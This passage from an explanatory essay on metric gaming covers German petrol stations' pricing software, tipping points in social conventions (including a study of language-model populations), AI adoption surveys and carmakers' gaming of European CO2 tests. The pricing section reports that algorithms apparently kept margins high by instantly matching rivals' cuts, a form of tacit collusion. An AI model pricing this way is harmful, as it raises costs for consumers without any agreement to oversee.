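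In postcodes with two stations, the results in the 2021 draft were:

| Stations in the pair that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| One | No change |
| Both | About 38% higher, or 3.2 cents a litre |

Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in their average margin after adopting the software. This is evidence that the software raised margins by weakening competition, because better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices would also have helped stations with no rivals.

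The pattern of price changes suggests how this could work. Where both stations had adopted, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Undercutting a rival who matches within minutes isn't profitable, so prices can stay high without any agreement between the owners.

The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, finds that margins in three-station markets also rise only if all the stations adopt. The size of the increase is less settled. An early draft that Assad posted put it at 28% in two-station markets. Clark and Ershov (2023), also in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarized a later version that found an increase of almost 40% in markets of two or three stations. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave a figure of 30% in its announcement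 of a talk by Ershov.

Clark and Ershov describe four markers of adoption, adding responses to crude oil prices and local weather and dropping the size of price changes. About 20% of stations met the new test, which lowered the estimated adoption share by a third, although no station had changed its software.

Inferring adoption from prices also makes the axis less independent of the outcome, because a station with a fast-moving rival may change its own prices more often and be mislabelled as an adopter. The researchers think this is rare, because they found many pairs with only one apparent adopter. There is also doubt about the software. A trade magazine advertised a product from the Danish firm a2i Systems to German stations in 2017, but the firm told the researchers it had never been active in Germany. The margin pattern is strong evidence that the way pairs of stations competed changed,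 and somewhat weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

A national average would have hidden most of this increase. If a fifth of stations adopted independently of one another, both stations would have adopted in 4% of pairs. If margins were 38% higher in those pairs and unchanged elsewhere, the average margin across all pairs would be only 1.5% higher.

The delay between adoption and its effect also makes the plot harder to interpret. Margins in pairs didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted, which the researchers interpret as the time the programs took to learn. Suppose an effect of this kind follows the S-curve in the table with a delay of exactly one year, and adoption stops in year four at 45%. The effect is then at 4.6% of its full size, because it reflects the pairs of the year before. A year later it reaches 20%, though adoption hasn't changed. Plotted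 against the share, this rise is a vertical line at 45%, which looks like a jump, and regulators might search for something special about that level.

### How many people it takes to change a convention

Adoption can have real jumps when a practice is worth following only if others follow it too, as with conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. A small group that refuses to follow the convention may then be able to overturn it.

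Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers paid ten groups of 20 participants to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on one, confederates began pushing an alternative. Every participant could meet every other. The researchers varied the proportion of confederates between groups.

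When the minority reached a critical size, it consistently overturned the established norm. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, the researchers' plain-language account in Atlas of Science, puts that size at about 25%, compared with the 51% that classical economic theory predicts. Each person in a group of about 20 is about five percentage points of the total, so the experiment can't locate the threshold very precisely.

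A simple model shows how a minority can be enough. Everyone uses the name A until a fraction $c$ of the group switches to B and never changes back. Each of the others remembers the last three names they heard and uses the more common one. If a share $x$ of the group is using B, the chance that at least two of three remembered names are B is $3x^2 - 2x^3$. The group therefore settles where

$$x = c + (1-c)\,(3x^2 - 2x^3)$$

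If $c$ is below one ninth, or about 11%, this equation has a solution with $x$ below a quarter, and B's share never rises past it. Above one ninth, the only solution is $x = 1$, so one more committed person can take B from a quarter of the group to all of it.

The threshold rises as people remember more names. It is about 20% with a memory of seven names and about 24% with eleven, and it approaches 50%, close to the classical answer, with a very long memory. Centola and colleagues also expect the critical size to vary with the setting, so there is no reason to treat 25% as a general constant.

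*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a similar study with language models in place of people. The models developed shared conventions by interacting with each other, and committed minorities could then replace those conventions.

Critics objected that the results were "observationally equivalent to data leakage". A model that had read about such experiments during training could produce the expected outcome from memory, and the data would look the same. The researchers defended their work in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but acknowledged that more work is needed. A game whose rules and usual outcome appear nowhere in the training text would be a better test.

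The experiments show that the share of people pushing a practice can be very different from the share who end up following it. In the model, 12% pushing produces 100% following. A plot against the share pushing has a jump that a plot against the share following can hide, just as the count of cheating teachers hid the jump in the gap. Neither experiment involves optimization of a metric in the sense that matters for Goodhart's law, however. Participants earn a reward for matching each other, and one name is as good as another, so the convention has no target to drift away from. The confederates don't respond to rewards at all.

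Tipping models also explain little about practices that benefit people regardless of what others do. A teacher with a bonus of $100 per point gains as much from drilling when no other school drills as when every school does. Tipping becomes plausible if the state rewards only schools above the average, since each school that drills raises the average the others have to beat.

### How widely and how hard

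Adoption share does not measure how intensely each adopter optimizes. Suppose 40% of schools use a program that tries ten sets of practice questions and keeps the one that raises scores most. Two years later, 44% of schools use the program, and it tries a thousand sets. By the best-of-n formula, optimization pressure per adopting school has risen from 1.40 nats to 5.91. The average over all schools has risen from 0.56 nats to 2.60, more than fourfold, while the adoption share has risen by a tenth.

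Surveys show that AI use is widespread but often shallow. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers have used AI on the job for at least one of eleven tasks. Only 24% of those had used it every day in the previous week, which is about 13% of all workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, reports that 69% of firms use AI but that executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI and about 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Those businesses aren't a representative sample, and the gap between the two figures is more informative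 than either figure alone.

Use can become more widespread and more frequent at the same time. Allen reports that the share of workers using generative AI at all rose by 31% in the year to November 2025, and the share using it daily rose by 32%. An analyst with only the first figure would have estimated the growth in daily use about right that year, but not the amount of use.

The adoption share does well on the test of direction only while depth of use stays roughly constant and the survey question doesn't change. It does well on independence when firms report their own use, and less well when researchers infer use from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

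How useful an adoption share is for attribution depends on which technology the survey asks about. In the Census working paper, 52% of the firms that use AI apply it to sales and marketing, 45% to strategy and business development and 41% to IT, and workers mostly use it for writing, analysing documents and finding information. A firm that summarizes contracts and a firm that tests thousands of advertisements against a click score each count as one adopter, but only the second is trying to raise a metric. The share of petrol stations with pricing software is much closer to what an analyst needs, because the software exists to raise a particular number.

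Adoption shares are hard to compare because adopters differ in size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a one-percentage-point rise in the share of firms adopting may come almost entirely from these businesses. In Willison's chart of the October 2026 figures, adoption was 23% among them and 41% among firms with at least 250 employees. Weighting by employment or sales helps, but neither weight reflects how many decisions each firm hands to a program.

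Adoption share saturates, unlike money and computing. Once every school uses the drilling program, the share stays at 100% however many question sets the program tries. If the gap keeps growing after that, it will appear as a vertical line at the right-hand edge of the plot.

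## Elapsed time, and European car emissions

Elapsed time has no upper limit, unlike adoption share, which stops at 100%. Every score also comes with a date, so anyone can plot a gap against elapsed time without surveys, company accounts or a copy of the system from before optimization. This is probably why charts of a failing metric usually have years on the horizontal axis.

Elapsed time does perfectly on independence, because it can be measured without knowing the gap. It fails the test of direction, because it increases whether the state doubles the bonus or abolishes it. Its worst weakness is attribution. Over ten years in the invented state, teachers learn which kinds of question come up every spring, the state raises the bonus, more schools buy the drilling program, and families move in and out. Any of these could widen the gap, and a plot by year shows only their combined effect.

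Suppose the gap has widened by 3 points a year for five years. A rising bonus, teachers still learning the test, or the program spreading from school to school could each have produced that steady increase. Now suppose the state freezes the bonus. If the rising bonus was the cause, the gap stops widening. If teachers are still learning the test, it keeps widening. If the program is still spreading, the gap widens until every school has it.

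### Calendar time and the age of a test

An analyst can measure elapsed time from a fixed date or from the day the test was introduced. As long as the state keeps one test, the two measures differ by a constant, so the analyst can't tell from the data which one matters. The difference changes when the state replaces the test, because the test's age resets to zero while the time since the fixed date keeps increasing.

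School testing has a familiar saw-tooth pattern. Scores climb for some years after a state adopts a test, drop when a new one replaces it, and then climb again. Part of each climb comes from teachers and pupils getting used to the test's format and the topics it covers most often, and that part does not carry over to a new test.

The size of the drop shows how much of the gap belonged to the old test. In this invented example, the gap widens by 2 points a year and a new test arrives in year five:

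| Year | Age of the test in years | Gap if the tricks work on one test only | Gap if half of them carry over | Gap if all of them carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The three columns are identical until the test changes. The state score could also drop because the new test is harder, so the analyst needs an audit measure that continues through the change.

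### Time and total output

Some skills depend more on practice than on time. A tutoring company may get better at raising scores with every exercise it sets, just as manufacturers expect a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative volume, the total number ever made, doubles. For such skills, cumulative volume looks like a better axis than the date.

The trouble is that volume often grows exponentially. If output at time $t$ is $q_0e^{rt}$, the total so far is

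$$Q = \int_{-\infty}^{t} q_0e^{rs}\,ds = \frac{q_0}{r}\,e^{rt} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log Q = rt + \log\frac{q_0}{r}$$

The logarithm of the total therefore rises in a straight line over time. A gap that widens by a fixed amount with each doubling of volume also widens by a fixed amount each year, so volume and elapsed time explain the data equally well. Steady output causes a similar problem, because the total itself then rises in a straight line.

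The effects of practice and time can be told apart only if the growth rate changes. Suppose the company sets 1 million exercises in its first year and doubles its output annually, reaching 16 million in year five and 31 million in total, while the gap widens by about 2 points a year. The company then holds its output at 16 million a year, so after three more years the total is 79 million, an increase of 1.35 doublings. Over those three years, the gap widens by 2.7 points if it depends on practice and by 6 points if it depends on time.

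### Official and on-road emissions

The long emissions record for new cars in Europe includes both a change of stakes and a change of test. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the European Union, a laboratory puts it on a treadmill for cars, runs it through a fixed series of speeds and measures its carbon dioxide (CO2) in grams per kilometre. This official value is the proxy, and the target is low emissions on the road. Drivers' fuel records can be the audit measure, because burning a litre of fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of CO2. The gap is the on-road value minus the official one, usually given as a percentage of the official value.

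The official value had few legal consequences until the EU announced a limit in 2007 and passed it into law in 2009. By 2015, the average official value of new cars could be no higher than 130 grams per kilometre.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) put the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that has followed the gap since 2012, published their report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*. From September 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory test meant to resemble real driving more closely.

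The new test produced a saw-tooth in the gap between official and on-road CO2 emissions. An earlier ICCT report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), found a gap of 32.7% for 2018 cars under the old test and 7.7% under the new one. The cars were no cleaner, but the new test gave them higher official values. A car that emits 165 grams per kilometre on the road has a gap of about a third if its official value is 124, and about 8% if its official value is 153.

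The gap then began to grow again. Dornoff and colleagues found that it reached 14.1% for cars built in 2022. Díaz and colleagues, using newer data, estimated it at 11% to 12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023 and found no further growth in 2024. Both estimates come from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use, and these meters show a gap of 18% for 2021 cars and 19% for 2023 cars.

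The widening gap between official and on-road emissions accounts for a large share of the reported progress. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official value of new cars fell by 28%, from 147 to 106 grams, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that on-road emissions fell by 15%. Electric cars account for nearly all of the on-road improvement. Excluding cars with no tailpipe emissions, the official average fell by 16% and the on-road average by 1%.

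The gap between official and on-road emissions is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery to charge and a combustion engine. Their on-road emissions exceeded the official figure by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023. The main reason is that the test assumes drivers use the battery for a much larger share of their distance than they do.

Some of that growth comes from the percentage scale. The ratio of on-road to official emissions rose from 3.65 to 5.01. If on-road emissions had stayed the same, a 27% drop in the official value would produce this change, increasing the percentage gap by half but the gap in grams by only about 10%. The 2023 figure also covers just 16% of that year's plug-in hybrids, compared with 54% for 2021.

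### Why the records disagree

The ICCT's reports put the gap for 2001 at 4%, 7% or 8%. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. It gives both the 7%, which is Spritmonitor's figure, and the 8%, which is the average over all sources. For 2017, the estimates from its sources ranged from 29% to 48%.

The largest systematic difference is between private and company cars. In 2017 Tietge and colleagues found an average gap of 36% for private cars and 42% for company cars, whose drivers often don't pay for their fuel and spend more time at motorway speeds.

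The measured gap also depends on how the cars are driven during the test. In 2016, the Spanish website km77.com lowered the top speed of its test drives to 120 kilometres per hour and started them later in the morning, in heavier traffic. For the 20 cars it tested both ways, the gap was 18 points smaller on average with the new drive. An analyst who missed this change might have credited the carmakers with a sudden improvement.

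The gap is 5 to 7 points larger in the on-board meter data than in the Spritmonitor data. Díaz and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but think car ownership is probably a key factor. Company cars make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe, and in earlier ICCT work their gap was about 8 points larger than that of private cars. Adding them in that proportion to an all-private sample would raise the average gap by about 4.8 points, which is most of the difference.

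Even estimates based on meter data differed for the same year. The European Commission's first analysis, based on about 608,000 cars registered in 2021, found a gap of about 22% for combustion and ordinary hybrid cars. Díaz and colleagues had data on 3.9 million cars from that year and found a gap of 18%. The Commission's sample included too many cars of some brands and none of others.

Changes in how the gap is calculated can also look like changes in actual emissions. Dornoff and colleagues assumed that one litre of petrol per 100 kilometres corresponds to 23.4 grams of CO2 per kilometre, while Díaz and colleagues, in the later report, used 22.78 and also a lower figure for diesel. These changes alone would reduce the earlier report's 14.1% gap for 2022 to 11% to 12%, in line with the later report. But the 2018 gap is almost the same in both reports, so something else in the processing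 must have changed as well. Under the new test, the gap grew by about 6 percentage points from 2018 to 2022 according to the earlier report, and by 3 or 4 according to the later one.

A constant difference between two sources doesn't affect where a curve bends. The gap rises until about 2015 in nearly all of the ICCT's sources, so its trend is much more certain than its level.

The meters may stop being an audit measure. EU law requires the Commission to work out how it could use meter readings to adjust each carmaker's CO2 figures from 2030, and Dornoff and colleagues propose starting the adjustments in 2027. Carmakers would then gain from low meter readings as well as from low test results. There would still be no reward tied to drivers' own fuel logs.

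### The emissions record on other axes

Tietge and colleagues give official and estimated on-road values for every year from 2001 to 2017, all under the old test. They estimated the on-road values by applying the German Spritmonitor gap to the EU's official averages.

| Year | Official value (g/km) | Estimated on-road value (g/km) | Gap (g/km) | Official value minus the 130 g limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
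| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 12 | No limit yet |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 16 | No limit yet |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 21 | 29 |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 29 | 10 |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 39 | −3 |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 44 | −10 |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 44 | −11 |

Official values fell by about 1% a year until 2007 and 3% a year afterwards. The gap widened by 1.5 grams a year until around 2007 and by nearly 3 grams a year afterwards. A reader who plotted these values by year would naturally conclude that the limit made the test less trustworthy, with each reported improvement containing more gaming than before.

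The bend doesn't survive when the official value is the horizontal axis, which makes the chart in effect a plot of the target against the proxy. Dividing the widening of the gap by the fall in the official value gives the share of each reported gram that never reached the road:

| Period | Fall in official value per year (g/km) | Gap opened per gram of official fall | Gap opened per year (g/km) |
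|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007 | 1.8 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 2007 to 2010 | 6.3 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| 2010 to 2015 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. On this axis, the curve bends the other way in 2007. About four fifths of the official improvement before 2007 was missing on the road, compared with only about two fifths of the improvement from 2007 to 2010. The gap still widened faster in the later period because official values were falling more than three times as fast, but most of that fall was real. From 2010 to 2015, the missing share rose again to three quarters. At that rate, another 10 grams of official improvement would reduce emissions on the road by only about 2.5 grams.

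The result also holds when the gap is measured in percentage points instead of grams. For each gram that official emissions fell, the gap grew by 0.56 points, then 0.40, then 0.80. Rounding doesn't explain it either, since changing the gap's growth by one gram in each period would still leave the middle figure well below the others. A greater weakness is that the comparison uses German drivers to represent the whole EU. The limit may also not account for all the real gains after 2007, because 2009 was a recession year and buyers may have chosen smaller cars.

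After 2015 the gap stopped growing and official values stopped falling. On the plot by year, this looks as if gaming had reached a ceiling. On the plot by official value, the last three points almost overlap, so there is hardly any curve to interpret. Tietge and colleagues suggest several reasons. Carmakers had met the 2015 limit and the next one wasn't due until 2020, they may have held back new models until the new test arrived, the loopholes may have run out, and buyers were turning away from diesel cars, which had larger gaps.

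Distance from the legal limit is the official value minus 130, so it gives the same curve with a different zero. As a measure of pressure, it is undefined before 2007, when there was no limit. It also implies that a carmaker close to the limit should be under less pressure than one far above it, yet the gap between official and real-world emissions widened by another 5 grams between 2013 and 2015, after the average car had already met the limit. National taxes may explain part of this, since many countries still rewarded each gram below the limit.

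The last axis is the number of years since the test began. For the old test alone, this only relabels the calendar years, but it allows a comparison with the new test. The EU last amended the old test in the 1990s. Touring Club Schweiz, a Swiss motoring association that tests about 20 popular models a year, found an average gap of zero in 1996 and 35% in 2017. On Spritmonitor, the gap was 7% in 2001 and didn't reach 13% until 2007, about a decade or more after the old test began. Under the new test, the gap reached 11% to 14% within five years.

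The age of the test therefore doesn't determine the size of the gap. The new test began under a binding legal limit, and carmakers already had years of practice, so a faster start than the old test's is unsurprising. Yet its gap has grown by 1 to 1.6 points a year, at most about half the old test's rate between 2007 and 2015. Its stricter procedure probably left less room for gaming, although the same stakes still push the gap upward.

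### The timing in Dutch fuel records

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) shows the timing more precisely, using records from a Dutch fuel card company. When a driver fills up with the card, the company records the litres and the driver types in the mileage. The final sample has 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015, nearly all in company cars.

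They dated each car by the year its version first went on sale. Tietge and colleagues found that a model's gap tends to jump when the manufacturer redesigns it and then stay level. The Volkswagen Passat's gap, for example, jumped after its 2010 facelift and its 2014 redesign. Manufacturers redesign different models in different years, so the market average hides these jumps, as a statewide average hides jumps at individual schools. Grouping cars by release year removes much of this smoothing.

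| Release year | Rise in the gap compared with 1998 or earlier (points) | Policy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.8 | No EU limit |
| 2007 | 8.5 | EU announces the limit |
| 2008 | 8.9 | France and Spain tie car taxes to emissions |
| 2009 | 13.7 | Limit becomes law, Germany changes its road tax |
| 2010 | 17.9 | Netherlands ties its registration tax to emissions |
| 2011 | 18.3 | |
| 2012 | 28.6 | First year of enforcement |
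| 2013 | 35.9 | |
| 2014 | 40.7 | |

The largest step, 10.3 points, came in the first year carmakers could be fined. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and Reynaert and Sallee calculate that carmakers would have paid an average fine of 1,250 euros per car if their fleets had not changed.

These estimates account for fuel type, car model, the month and year of driving, and the distance each driver covers. Because drivers filled up both 2008 and 2009 cars in 2010, the researchers could separate the effect of a car's release year from the effects of the year it was driven, such as any change in petrol prices or traffic.

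A car's age equals the year of driving minus the release year, so no data set can separate the effects of all three without an extra assumption. Reynaert and Sallee assumed that the gap didn't depend on release year before 2006, which reduced their estimate of the rise by 2014 from 41 points to 34. That assumption is doubtful, because the German records show the gap rising slowly in those years. But Reynaert and Sallee found a steep rise after 2007 in every version of their analysis.

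They also checked whether carmakers were gaming only some of their models. If so, the gaps should have become more spread out among models released in the same year. The spread stayed about the same while the whole distribution moved up, and all ten leading brands they compared had much larger gaps after 2010. The tricks described in industry accounts, such as taping over seams, removing side mirrors and over-inflating the tyres of test cars, would work on almost any model once an engineer has worked them out.

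The timing makes policy the most likely cause, but not a certain one. The EU announced the limit years before enforcing it and applied it to every carmaker, so there was no sudden shock and no unaffected group for comparison. Reynaert and Sallee call the evidence suggestive and say they can't think of a plausible alternative. Air conditioning and entertainment systems, which are off during the test, also became more common, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap rose so steeply from 2007 onward.

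The limit can't explain the earlier growth either. In the German-based series, the gap widened by 32 grams between 2001 and 2015, and 9 of those grams came before the EU announced any limit. Carmakers already had to print the official value in advertisements and on labels, so a low value could attract buyers even without a limit.

### What carmakers and buyers gain

Reynaert and Sallee's model has both of these motives. Let $g$ be the amount by which a carmaker understates its car's fuel consumption, and $h(g)$ the cost of doing so. The carmaker games until the cost of a little more equals the gain:

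$$h'(g) = \lambda D + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,M\,|D'|$$

The first term is the regulatory motive, the reward per unit of proxy that the law adds. Here $D$ is the number of cars sold, and $\lambda$ is the value per car of loosening the limit by one unit, which is zero without a limit. The second term is the advertising motive, which existed before the law. Here $1-\alpha$ is the share of the gaming that buyers fail to notice, $\beta$ is the lifetime fuel cost of one unit of consumption, $M$ is the profit per car, and $|D'|$ is the number of extra sales from a one-euro fall in perceived cost.

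In simulations of the Dutch car market of 2007, the policy roughly triples one firm's gain from gaming when all its rivals are honest. In the German-based record, the percentage gap widened by 1.0 points a year before 2007 and 2.9 points a year in the eight years after, also about a threefold rise. The match is probably a coincidence, since one figure measures profit and the other measures how fast a gap widened.

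Car buyers can benefit from gaming even if they believe the official values. Suppose 100 people would buy a certain car if there were no emissions limit. Meeting the limit honestly adds 1,000 euros to the price but saves 400 euros of fuel over the car's life, a net cost of 600 euros per buyer. If 10 buyers drop out for every 200 euros of extra cost, 70 still buy and lose 600 euros each, while the 30 who drop out lose 300 euros each on average. The total loss is 51,000 euros.

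If the carmaker games the test instead, the car doesn't change, but buyers think they will save 400 euros on fuel, so the carmaker raises the price by 200 euros. The 100 original buyers lose 200 euros each. Another 10 people buy by mistake, because the car looks 200 euros cheaper overall, and they lose 300 euros each on average. Compared with no limit, buyers lose 23,000 euros in total, less than half of what they lose under honest compliance.

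Reynaert and Sallee's simulations give similar results with real cars. The simulations required each firm to cut its average official value by 5%. When firms complied honestly by changing prices to shift sales toward more efficient cars, median prices rose by 1,860 euros. Gaming avoided most of that increase, and the harm from mistaken choices was about a tenth as large as the benefit from lower prices. The published version, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021), reports that buyers gain overall from gaming under a wide range of assumptions.

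The result counts only buyers' own money, not the climate damage that the limit was meant to reduce. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the official fuel savings since the policy began were false. The German-based series gives 58% for 2007 to 2014. They value the missing reductions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming $40 per ton of CO2.

Whether gaming helps buyers also depends on how expensive honest compliance is for them. If fuel-saving technology costs as little as the EU's engineering estimates suggest, or if buyers undervalue fuel savings when they choose a car, then the limit benefits buyers and gaming removes that benefit. Gaming also doesn't help buyers when a government taxes fuel instead of limiting official emissions values, because drivers pay the tax on every litre they burn, whatever the laboratory measured.
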